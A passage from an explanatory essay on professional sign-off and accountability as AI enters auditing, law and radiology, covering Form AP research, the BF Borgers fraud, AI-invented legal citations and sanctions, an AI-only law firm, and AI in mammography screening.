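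This could change, but slowly. In May 2026 the board's new leaders dropped nearly all of their predecessors' pending projects, keeping only research into the technology that auditors use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB to Seek Public Input on Standard-Setting Agenda for First Time* describes the research as an old project without a firm timetable, meant to determine whether auditors' and companies' growing use of technology calls for guidance, new standards or other action. The board also invited comments on its agenda until August 7. The audit firm Grant Thornton has asked it for principle-based guidance on AI, to reduce uncertainty and encourage consistent use.

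By November the research had not led to a new standard. The recent items in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* are a proposal about the letters auditors write to underwriters of share and bond issues, and amendments, effective December 15, to its standard on firms' quality-control systems.

The two countries also differ in how visibly they identify the partner. A UK rule has required partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. American partners still sign only the firm's name. Since January 31, 2017, PCAOB Rule 3211 has required the firm to name the partner in a separate document, Form AP, which the board publishes on its website up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing.

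Form AP was a compromise. As Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) recount in *What's in a Name?*, the PCAOB raised the idea of a personal signature in 2009, arguing that signing would make partners feel more accountable. The large audit firms replied that partners already had strong reasons to protect their reputations. They also warned that personal signatures would expose partners to more lawsuits, and that worried partners would carry out unnecessary procedures at the client's expense. The Council of Institutional Investors continued to support the signature and was disappointed with the form.

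### Does a personal signature improve the work?

Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they infer it from the company's accounts. A common measure is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid, such as a sale on credit or an estimate of future losses. If they are much larger or smaller than expected for the company's business, its managers may be manipulating the results, which a strict auditor should make harder.

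The best-known evidence in favour of signatures comes from the UK. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after signatures became mandatory, and also compared them with matched companies in the US and other European countries. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell and companies became less likely to only just meet an earnings target. Auditors charged higher fees and more often issued qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. Relative to a control group, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041, based on 2,104 observations. Accruals are usually expressed as a share of total assets, so this is a large effect, equal to about 4% of assets.

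Li then helped to test the American rule and found much less. Cunningham, Li and their colleagues first compared the last audit before partners were named with the first one after, using between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. Abnormal accruals fell here too, but they might have fallen without the rule. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a group that the rule should not have affected.

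One control group consisted of large companies that had already named the partner in published material from their annual meetings. A second consisted of companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect. Compared with these groups, eight of the nine measures of quality showed no significant change. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that had already named their partners, but not compared with the second group.

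A study can find no statistically significant effect because it is too small to detect a real one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated that their study could have missed an effect of at most a third of a standard deviation on any of the eight measures. For abnormal accruals, measured against the companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. An effect as large as the British one lies well outside that range. Accruals showed signs of improvement at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of litigation, but the other measures did not.

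In *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, Blay, Gooden and colleagues tested the effect of signing separately from that of being named. They used a small experimental market where some participants played auditors and could misreport. One version had no identity requirement, one disclosed the auditor's name, and one disclosed the name and required a signature. Disclosure reduced misreporting, and the signature reduced it further, mainly among participants who were more sensitive to social norms.

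The penalty for misreporting was only five cents, according to *Experimental Examination of Audit Reporting Standards Data* (Gooden, 2025). That data comes from a follow-up experiment with students, which raised the penalty to 25 cents and added a version in which auditors signed but stayed anonymous. Participants had no career, employer or lawyer to think about. The experiment is good evidence that signing can affect people's honesty when little else discourages misreporting, but it is weak evidence about how signing affects partners at large firms.

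### Why the results differ

Signing alone can't explain the British result, because Dutch partners also signed and a study detected no substantial improvement there. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared several measures before and after the Netherlands, which had no tradition of personal signatures, introduced its rule, using the UK as a comparison. Signing may still be part of the explanation, since British partners sign the report and American partners do not. The experiment suggests that the signature has an effect of its own, and a name on a regulator's website a month later may not feel like much of a commitment.

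American partners may also have had less room to improve. Shareholders in the US can bring class actions, which British law prohibits, and the PCAOB already inspected the firms and could penalise partners personally. Partners who already had these reasons to be careful would gain little extra motivation from Form AP. This would explain the American result, but Cunningham and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is this or the weakness of the form itself.

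The British result is also open to doubt. *The facade of accountability*, a 2025 study of the same UK rule, compares British companies with those in four European markets that had required signatures earlier. It reports that abnormal accruals rose after the rule, as did real earnings management, in which managers change actual business decisions to reach a target, for example by delaying maintenance. The rule took effect just after the 2008 financial crash, when companies' profits and auditors' caution were changing for many other reasons. A control group removes those influences only if they affected both groups in the same way, and the opposite findings suggest that the results depend heavily on which countries are used for comparison.

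Requiring the engagement partner to sign might lead colleagues, perhaps including quality reviewers, to check the audit less carefully. Basu and Shekhar (2019) argue from an economic model that partners who share a firm's reputation have reason to monitor each other, and that naming one partner for each audit reduces this monitoring. Under some conditions in the model, the loss of monitoring outweighs the extra care that the named partner takes.

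Together, the studies don't show that a personal signature reliably improves audits. It may help where partners otherwise face little personal risk, but the strongest evidence for this comes from one country in one unusual period.

### Reviews that never happened

All these studies assume that someone did the audit work, but at BF Borgers, a Colorado firm whose clients included Donald Trump's media company, often nobody had. In May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with failures affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In that period 369 clients made filings that relied on the firm's work, and at least 75% of those filings contained audits or reviews that did not comply with PCAOB standards. The firm still stated in audit reports included in more than 500 filings that it had followed those standards.

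According to the SEC's order, staff copied workpapers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and presented them as new. The workpapers described planning meetings that never took place and stated that Borgers and an engagement quality reviewer had approved the work. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* explains that BF Borgers's software recorded separate electronic sign-offs from the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer. Borgers gave one employee the usernames, and that employee entered all the sign-offs within seconds of each other. By the law firm's account of the order, 1,625 filings and other public reports lacked the required quality review, including 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly filings by public companies.

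The workpapers carried all the required approvals, so anyone who checked only for approvals would have passed them. But the timestamps showed that the sign-offs were made within a few seconds, which is too little time to prepare, supervise and independently review a workpaper. Auditors risk the same mistake when they test a client's software controls by looking for recorded approvals of changes.

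The PCAOB's inspectors had checked the work behind the approvals well before the SEC acted. *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reports serious deficiencies in all ten audits that they examined, compared with eight of nine in 2019. For one client, the firm had done nothing to verify that the money customers supposedly owed was real. For another, it completed and reviewed a significant number of its procedures after the audit report had come out. The PCAOB later reported a deficiency rate of 34% across all the firms it inspected in 2021. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so neither figure describes a typical audit, but the gap is still very wide.

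The workload alone should have raised doubts. Between the two inspections, the firm grew from 80 public-company clients to 168, while the number of engagement partners rose from three to four. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, the inspectors found that one partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year. A partner who spent 2,000 hours on nothing but those audits would have averaged less than 14 hours on each.

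Yet the firm kept its clients and continued to sign audits. American law prevents the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm deals with them within 12 months, so clients could not at first read the inspectors' criticism of the workload. Canada's regulator moved faster, inspecting two of the firm's audits in 2023 and taking enforcement action by the end of November, according to CPAB's *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC*. The SEC imposed penalties of $12 million on the firm and $2 million on Borgers, and permanently barred both from practising before it as accountants. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

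### What inspection adds to a signature

Suppose skipping a review saves a partner $5,000 and detection would cost the partner $500,000. Skipping it pays if the chance of detection is below 1%. A signature makes it easier to decide whom to punish, but it does not raise the chance of detection unless somebody inspects the work and the regulator acts on the findings. Regulators inspected BF Borgers for years without removing its right to sign, and the eventual penalties came to about $9,000 per affected filing. Before the bans, skipping the work may well have been cheaper than doing it.

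Without inspection, an investor would also have trouble telling a careful auditor from a careless one by results. If 3% of companies had materially wrong accounts, an auditor who approved everything unread would still give the right opinion 97% of the time. This bears on the argument in *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. The PCAOB's then chair called a deficiency rate of 46% "unacceptably high", but opinions can be accurate despite such a rate, because a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, not that the opinion was wrong. In the 2021 inspection of BF Borgers, the PCAOB listed no audits with an incorrect opinion, but cautioned that inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts themselves are misstated.

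Neither figure measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. A regulator or firm could plant errors in workpapers to learn which human reviews protect investors, and therefore which ones a firm could safely hand to AI.

AI also makes false workpapers harder to recognise. BF Borgers reused old files, so an inspector could find the copying by comparing one year with the next. A language model could write a fresh, plausible account of a test that nobody performed, with different wording for every client. Inspectors would then have to repeat some of the tests, by checking the retailer's delivery notes or asking its customers what they owed.

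## Lawyers' signatures on court filings

Courts keep finding filings that cite cases an AI system invented, even though lawyers are easy to hold accountable for these errors. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an audit opinion was wrong, but anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The filing also names the lawyer who signed it, and judges punish offenders in public. That the errors continue under these conditions suggests that accountability alone is not enough to make signers check AI output.

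### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires at least one attorney of record, or the party personally if they have no lawyer, to sign every pleading and written motion. The signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it, but does not guarantee that the arguments are correct.

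A lawyer may therefore sign a brief that a colleague or a program drafted entirely, as long as the lawyer makes the inquiry. An engineer could not seal work that they had not directed. But a lawyer has less freedom than an audit partner to rely on other people's checks. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) applied a Delaware rule with the same wording on this point. She wrote that the duty of inquiry is nondelegable, and that counsel cannot fulfill it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

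The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, explains how lawyers' existing ethical duties apply to generative AI. It is advisory, since state authorities discipline lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes two of its main points. Managers at law firms must set clear policies on AI use, and the amount of checking a lawyer needs to do depends on the tool and the task, with no set minimum.

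Opinion 512 and Will's order could require different amounts of checking as the tools improve. Opinion 512 leaves room for a lawyer to check less when a tool is more reliable, much as the FRC's guidance does for auditors. On a strict reading of Will's order, a lawyer who relied on a program to check citations would breach the duty even if the program missed fewer errors than a person would.

Richmond (2025) writes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court documents without considering the significance of doing so.

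### Why the count is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 23, 2026, the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

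Many of these cases provide no evidence about lawyers' signatures, because the person who signed was not a lawyer. Vaquill downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 through October 10.

The database also does not count every false filing. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It omits fake citations that nobody notices and those that a judge notices but does not write about, but some of the entries it does include record only a warning.

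Calculating an error rate from the count also requires the number of filings that AI helped to write. Suppose that people file 100,000 AI-assisted papers in a year, 2% of them contain an invented citation, and courts mention a tenth of those in written decisions. The database gains 200 cases. If the next year brings 300,000 such papers and the error rate falls to 1%, it gains 300, so the count rises even though the error rate has halved.

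It is hard to tell how many court filings are written with AI help. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints in four county courts. The study found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints it examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Lawyers are using AI more too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

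In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The share fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

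Even a low rate of fakes per citation adds up over a brief. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the lowest of those rates, and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones, which take longer to check. *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers complaints filed in federal court by people representing themselves. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that a detector flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words. The median before ChatGPT was 3.98.

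The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and does not regard invented citations as a major problem. The decline doesn't necessarily conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, because the newest model they tested was already about a year old by then.

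Delays may also explain some of the fall. Courts can take months to rule on a false filing, and Charlotin can take longer to find the ruling. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now has about 940 cases from before 2026, but it listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Most of the difference must be older cases found later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

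In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed invented citations. The firm represented liquidators from the British Virgin Islands who were trying to recover the assets of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of running scams with forced labour. On April 9 it filed an emergency motion asking the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for temporary relief, some of it *ex parte*, meaning without first hearing from the other side.

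Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and tracked who had done so. Its office manual told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and a separate procedure required a review of citations, whether a person or AI had produced them. In a letter to the judge quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), the partner Andrew Dietderich admitted that the people preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy. The citation review then missed the false citations, as well as other errors that seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes.

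Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors and pointed some of them out in a public filing. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), Dietderich learned of the problem on the evening of Thursday, April 16. He called Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and wrote to the judge on Saturday. The letter came with a list of roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related papers. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers, and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. According to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), Dietderich wrote that the firm had reviewed its other filings in the case and found AI hallucinations only in the motion.

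The firm was still counsel for the liquidators when the court recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings, which Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026) dates to June 11. Above the Law estimates that the errors delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks.

Lawyers at Boies Schiller caught the AI errors in this episode. They had a strong reason to look up every case, whereas the filing firm's own reviewers were checking a colleague's urgent draft and probably expected it to be sound. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission forum, treats the episode as proof that the person who signs is only a shield. It also treats it as proof that no human review can catch confident AI errors, which goes too far.

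Opponents in court have a motive to find mistakes in a filing, a safeguard that engineers and auditors usually lack. But this check happens only after filing, and it would fail if a judge granted an *ex parte* request before the other side had read it. It also shifts the work of checking from the signer to the opponent and the court.

### Sanctions and what they change

The penalties vary widely. Choe-Groves, a federal judge sitting in Delaware, declined to sanction a lawyer who understood the seriousness of what he had done, but warned him about future mistakes (Choe-Groves, 2026). Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November another judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

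Other penalties restrict a lawyer's ability to work. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to Vaquill. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes how a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay costs of up to $10,000. A judge can also end the case, which can hurt the client more than the lawyer. A New York judge did so over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

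The largest American figure in Vaquill's count is $110,204, from orders of December 2025 and March 2026 in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Such figures mix fines with awards of the other side's legal fees. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 158 list an amount above $1, and the median of those amounts is $3,000. At $400 an hour, $3,000 would pay for seven and a half hours of a lawyer's time, and a thorough check of a long brief could easily take that long.

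Will's Delaware case shows that knowing the risks may do little to help a lawyer. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its internal training on AI. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense arguments, gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed without verifying the authorities himself. When the other side exposed the fabricated quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The Oregon court had called a similar correction a cover-up.

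*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the matter ended in November, when Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. Under the rule, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but Will spared Rollo's firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo had full control over the brief, so this was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. The outcome still gives firms a reason to invest in policies and training records, which protected this firm but did not improve the filing.

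The evidence that sanctions make lawyers check more is weak. Entries involving American lawyers kept rising after the first well-known fine, $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, though AI use was rising too. The recent fall could be due to better models rather than deterrence. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the two explanations, because both groups benefit from better models but only lawyers can lose their licence. If sanctions work, false citations should fall faster among lawyers, after adjusting for how much each group uses AI and which tools it uses.

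Sanctions may affect what lawyers do after they are caught more than what they do before. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. Sullivan & Cromwell's prompt and detailed apology fits that incentive, though any firm with a reputation to protect might have done the same.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, released in 2025, detected 84.4% of the errors when it could search legal databases. Judging by its overall score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and it missed nearly half of the wrong page references. Limited access to commercial databases hurt the systems' performance. There appears to be no comparable detection rate for lawyers, so it is unclear whether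 a hurried associate would do better.

### Garfield AI

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its service entirely through an AI system. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It was founded by a commercial litigator and a quantum physicist, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* reports that it charges £2 for a polite reminder to the debtor, £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action, and £50 for the documents that start a claim.

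The client must approve each step. The SRA describes Garfield as "not autonomous" because it acts only once the client has agreed. This approval is a real check on the facts but a weak one on the law. A café owner owed £3,000 can tell whether the letter gives the right debtor and amount, but probably not whether the particulars of claim meet the court's rules.

Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of all law firms. The SRA referred to processes for checking quality, with closer oversight of claims during the launch, but did not describe a solicitor approving every document. The firm could afford little more review at its current prices. If a solicitor's time cost £150 an hour, three minutes of reading would use up the whole fee for a £7.50 letter.

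The SRA dealt with the risk of invented citations by ensuring that Garfield cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models. This restriction has little effect on the firm because most small debt claims depend on an invoice and a contract, but a firm that argued appeals could not work this way.

IBA's *Future of law* notes that the SRA has since authorised a second such firm, LawFairy. Neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have published figures on errors, complaints or how often Garfield's claims succeed. Garfield's authorisation shows that a regulator will accept the arrangement, but it doesn't yet show whether the arrangement works well.

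### The right to practise or the accuracy of the systems

American rules do not always require a lawyer to review a court filing. Under Rule 11, people who represent themselves can sign their own filings, including ones that an AI system wrote in full. The 885 database entries for self-represented litigants show what can happen when no lawyer checks the work of a system that is not yet accurate enough. Many of these litigants could not afford a lawyer, so AI did not replace a lawyer's review in their cases.

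The rules matter more to anyone who wants to sell such a service. Most American states let only licensed lawyers give legal advice for a fee, and companies generally cannot represent themselves in federal court. Even if a program drafted flawless debt claims, a company would still need a lawyer to sign them in federal court. For routine filings like these, the need for a licensed lawyer may already be the main limit on automation. Utah and Arizona have begun to allow new kinds of legal provider, including some built around technology, according to the IBA.

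The licensing requirement and doubts about AI would each be enough to keep a person involved in a complex dispute, as in the design of a hospital. Better software would remove only the doubts. A system that reliably looked up every case before citing it would weaken the argument for barring Garfield from proposing case law, but a named solicitor would still have to be accountable for the result.

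## Radiologists' signed reports

Radiologists interpret medical images and sign reports that other doctors act on, often without being able to read the scan as well themselves. Unlike engineering, auditing and law, radiology seems to have published detection rates, because a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a second reader can reveal what the first reader missed.

### From scan to report

Suppose a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with slurred speech and a weak arm. A clot-dissolving drug may limit the damage if a clot has blocked an artery in the brain, but it can make things much worse if the brain is bleeding. A technologist takes a CT scan. Software may check the images first and move the scan up the queue if it detects signs of bleeding. A radiologist then studies the images, compares them with any earlier scans, dictates a report and signs it. In an emergency, the radiologist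 may phone the result through before signing, so the treatment decision can come before the sign-off.

Older software highlights a spot for the radiologist to examine and write up. Newer generative systems process the whole image and draft many of the findings (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). In June the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, gave two such tools for chest X-rays its breakthrough designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not allow a company to sell the tool. Aidoc's drafting tool, First Read, was still investigational on November 30, when the company announced a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*). A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report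 is in much the same position as a lawyer who signs a brief that a program wrote.

### Rules that call for a physician

American device law defines most radiology software as an aid to a doctor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* specifies that "diagnostic and patient management decisions are made by the clinical user". The rule for software that marks possible abnormalities, which ETO AGORA's *Medical image analyzer* reproduces, describes a device "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". These rules govern the uses for which a manufacturer may sell the software. A company that wants its software to make decisions without a doctor can ask the FDA to authorise a new type of device, as the maker of an autonomous eye-screening system did in 2018.

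The law is stricter for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* requires physicians who interpret them to have a state medical licence and specialist certification or training. New readers must have interpreted at least 240 examinations under supervision within six months, and established readers must interpret at least 960 every two years. Each report must also name the interpreting physician, according to UCLA Health's *Regulations and Standards*. A clinic that let software issue these reports alone would therefore break the rules, however accurate the software was.

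For other scans, much of the pressure comes from payment rules. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has long required hospitals to have the practitioner who interprets a scan sign the report. It also pays a separate fee for a physician's interpretation. A hospital that relied on software alone could still charge for taking the image but would lose that fee. Medicare's rules are also law, but they bind only hospitals that participate in the programme, which nearly all do. State licensing laws also limit automation by generally reserving diagnosis for licensed clinicians.

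Hospital credentials and malpractice cover depend more on hospital policy than on law. A hospital's medical staff decides which doctors may interpret which scans. Some states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, but more often the hospital requires it. A hospital could change its own policy without waiting for a legislature, but it would then need an insurer willing to cover reports that no doctor had read.

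American device rules did not move toward autonomy in 2026. Harrison.ai, an AI company, had petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of assistive radiology software from its usual review before sale. The FDA refused on April 1 (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). Even if the petition had succeeded, the software would still have been a tool for radiologists to use. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so the review has not kept such tools off the market.

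European device law has been more permissive toward software that works alone, so the number of people who read a scan depends more on each country's medical guidelines. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Germany's programme requires two independent readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025).

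### Fewer readings in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make many of those second readings unnecessary. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

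Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers at screening, 29% more than the 262 found in the control group, while doing 44% less reading, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Reading 100 women's mammograms twice each takes 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly 88 of every 100 mammograms must have had only one reading by a radiologist.

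The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Chance could explain the difference, so ecancer's statement that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12% is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit.

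The detection rate (sensitivity) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the additional ones would probably have come to light at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm raises the detection rate without helping the patient. An expert panel took a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

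Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial didn't test reading mammograms without a radiologist, so it isn't evidence against doing so either. It was also limited to one country, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

Other European results are similar. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests. In the Danish capital region, which now uses AI in its screening programme, the amount of reading fell by 33.5% and recalls fell by 20.5%, and radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women.

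American clinics cannot save work in the same way, because usually only one radiologist reads each screening mammogram. Cutting a reading would mean removing the only reader, which federal rules forbid.

### Normal scans that nobody reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first European certification to sell AI that reports a mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software may do this only for cases it classifies as clearly normal, and only in organised screening programmes. At least one radiologist must read every other mammogram. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of time.

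The main study behind the certification covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But as The Next Web points out, those radiologists were reading mammograms with AI support, and they chose when to use it. The study therefore doesn't show how many cancers the software would miss if nobody looked at the scans it cleared.

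A trial in *Nature Medicine* came closer to testing this. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a method in which AI reported low-risk mammograms as normal and radiologists read the remaining third. This method found about 15% more cancers than standard reading but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The trial applied both methods to the mammograms of all 31,301 women, so two radiologists still read every one. This is a good way to test an autonomous system safely, but it cannot show how well a clinic would notice the software's mistakes once two radiologists no longer read every mammogram.

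An autonomous system need not be perfect to be worth using. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 650 of whom have cancer, and software clears the mammograms of 60,000. If ten of those 60,000 women have cancer, no radiologist will have a chance to find it. But two radiologists might also have missed some of the ten, and they now have more time for the other 40,000 mammograms. With a stricter threshold for clearing scans, the software would miss fewer cancers but leave radiologists more scans to read. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University who studies how radiologists use AI, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh this trade-off for itself.

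Performance can also change after approval. In 2020, two American radiology organisations urged the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, partly because algorithms often performed poorly on different patient populations, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Radiologists have an interest in keeping the work, but Vara also says that new machines, sites and groups of patients can make a system less accurate. Its product monitors each site and returns all the reading to radiologists if measures such as the cancer detection rate move outside set limits.

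The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports that ChestLink, a tool from the company Oxipit, was cleared in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. European hospitals have therefore had a legal way to automate part of this work for more than four years, but the clearance doesn't show how many use it or how often the tool is wrong. In the US, the FDA cleared the chest X-ray software qXR-Detect in early 2026, but *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* (Hall, 2026) reports that it only assists with findings.

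Sorting normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones is difficult. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) tested an AI tool as a second reader of 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. The tool disagreed with 21.1% of the reports, and someone had to check each disagreement. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed only 35 clinically relevant misses, about one for every 150 disagreements. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which alerts are real.

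### The missed brain bleed

If software flags a problem that the radiologist doesn't see, the radiologist must either order extra tests or disagree with the software, and that disagreement may later come up in court. Bernstein and researchers from Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall tested how jurors might judge such a disagreement. *Nature Health* published the experiment on March 10, 2026, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it.

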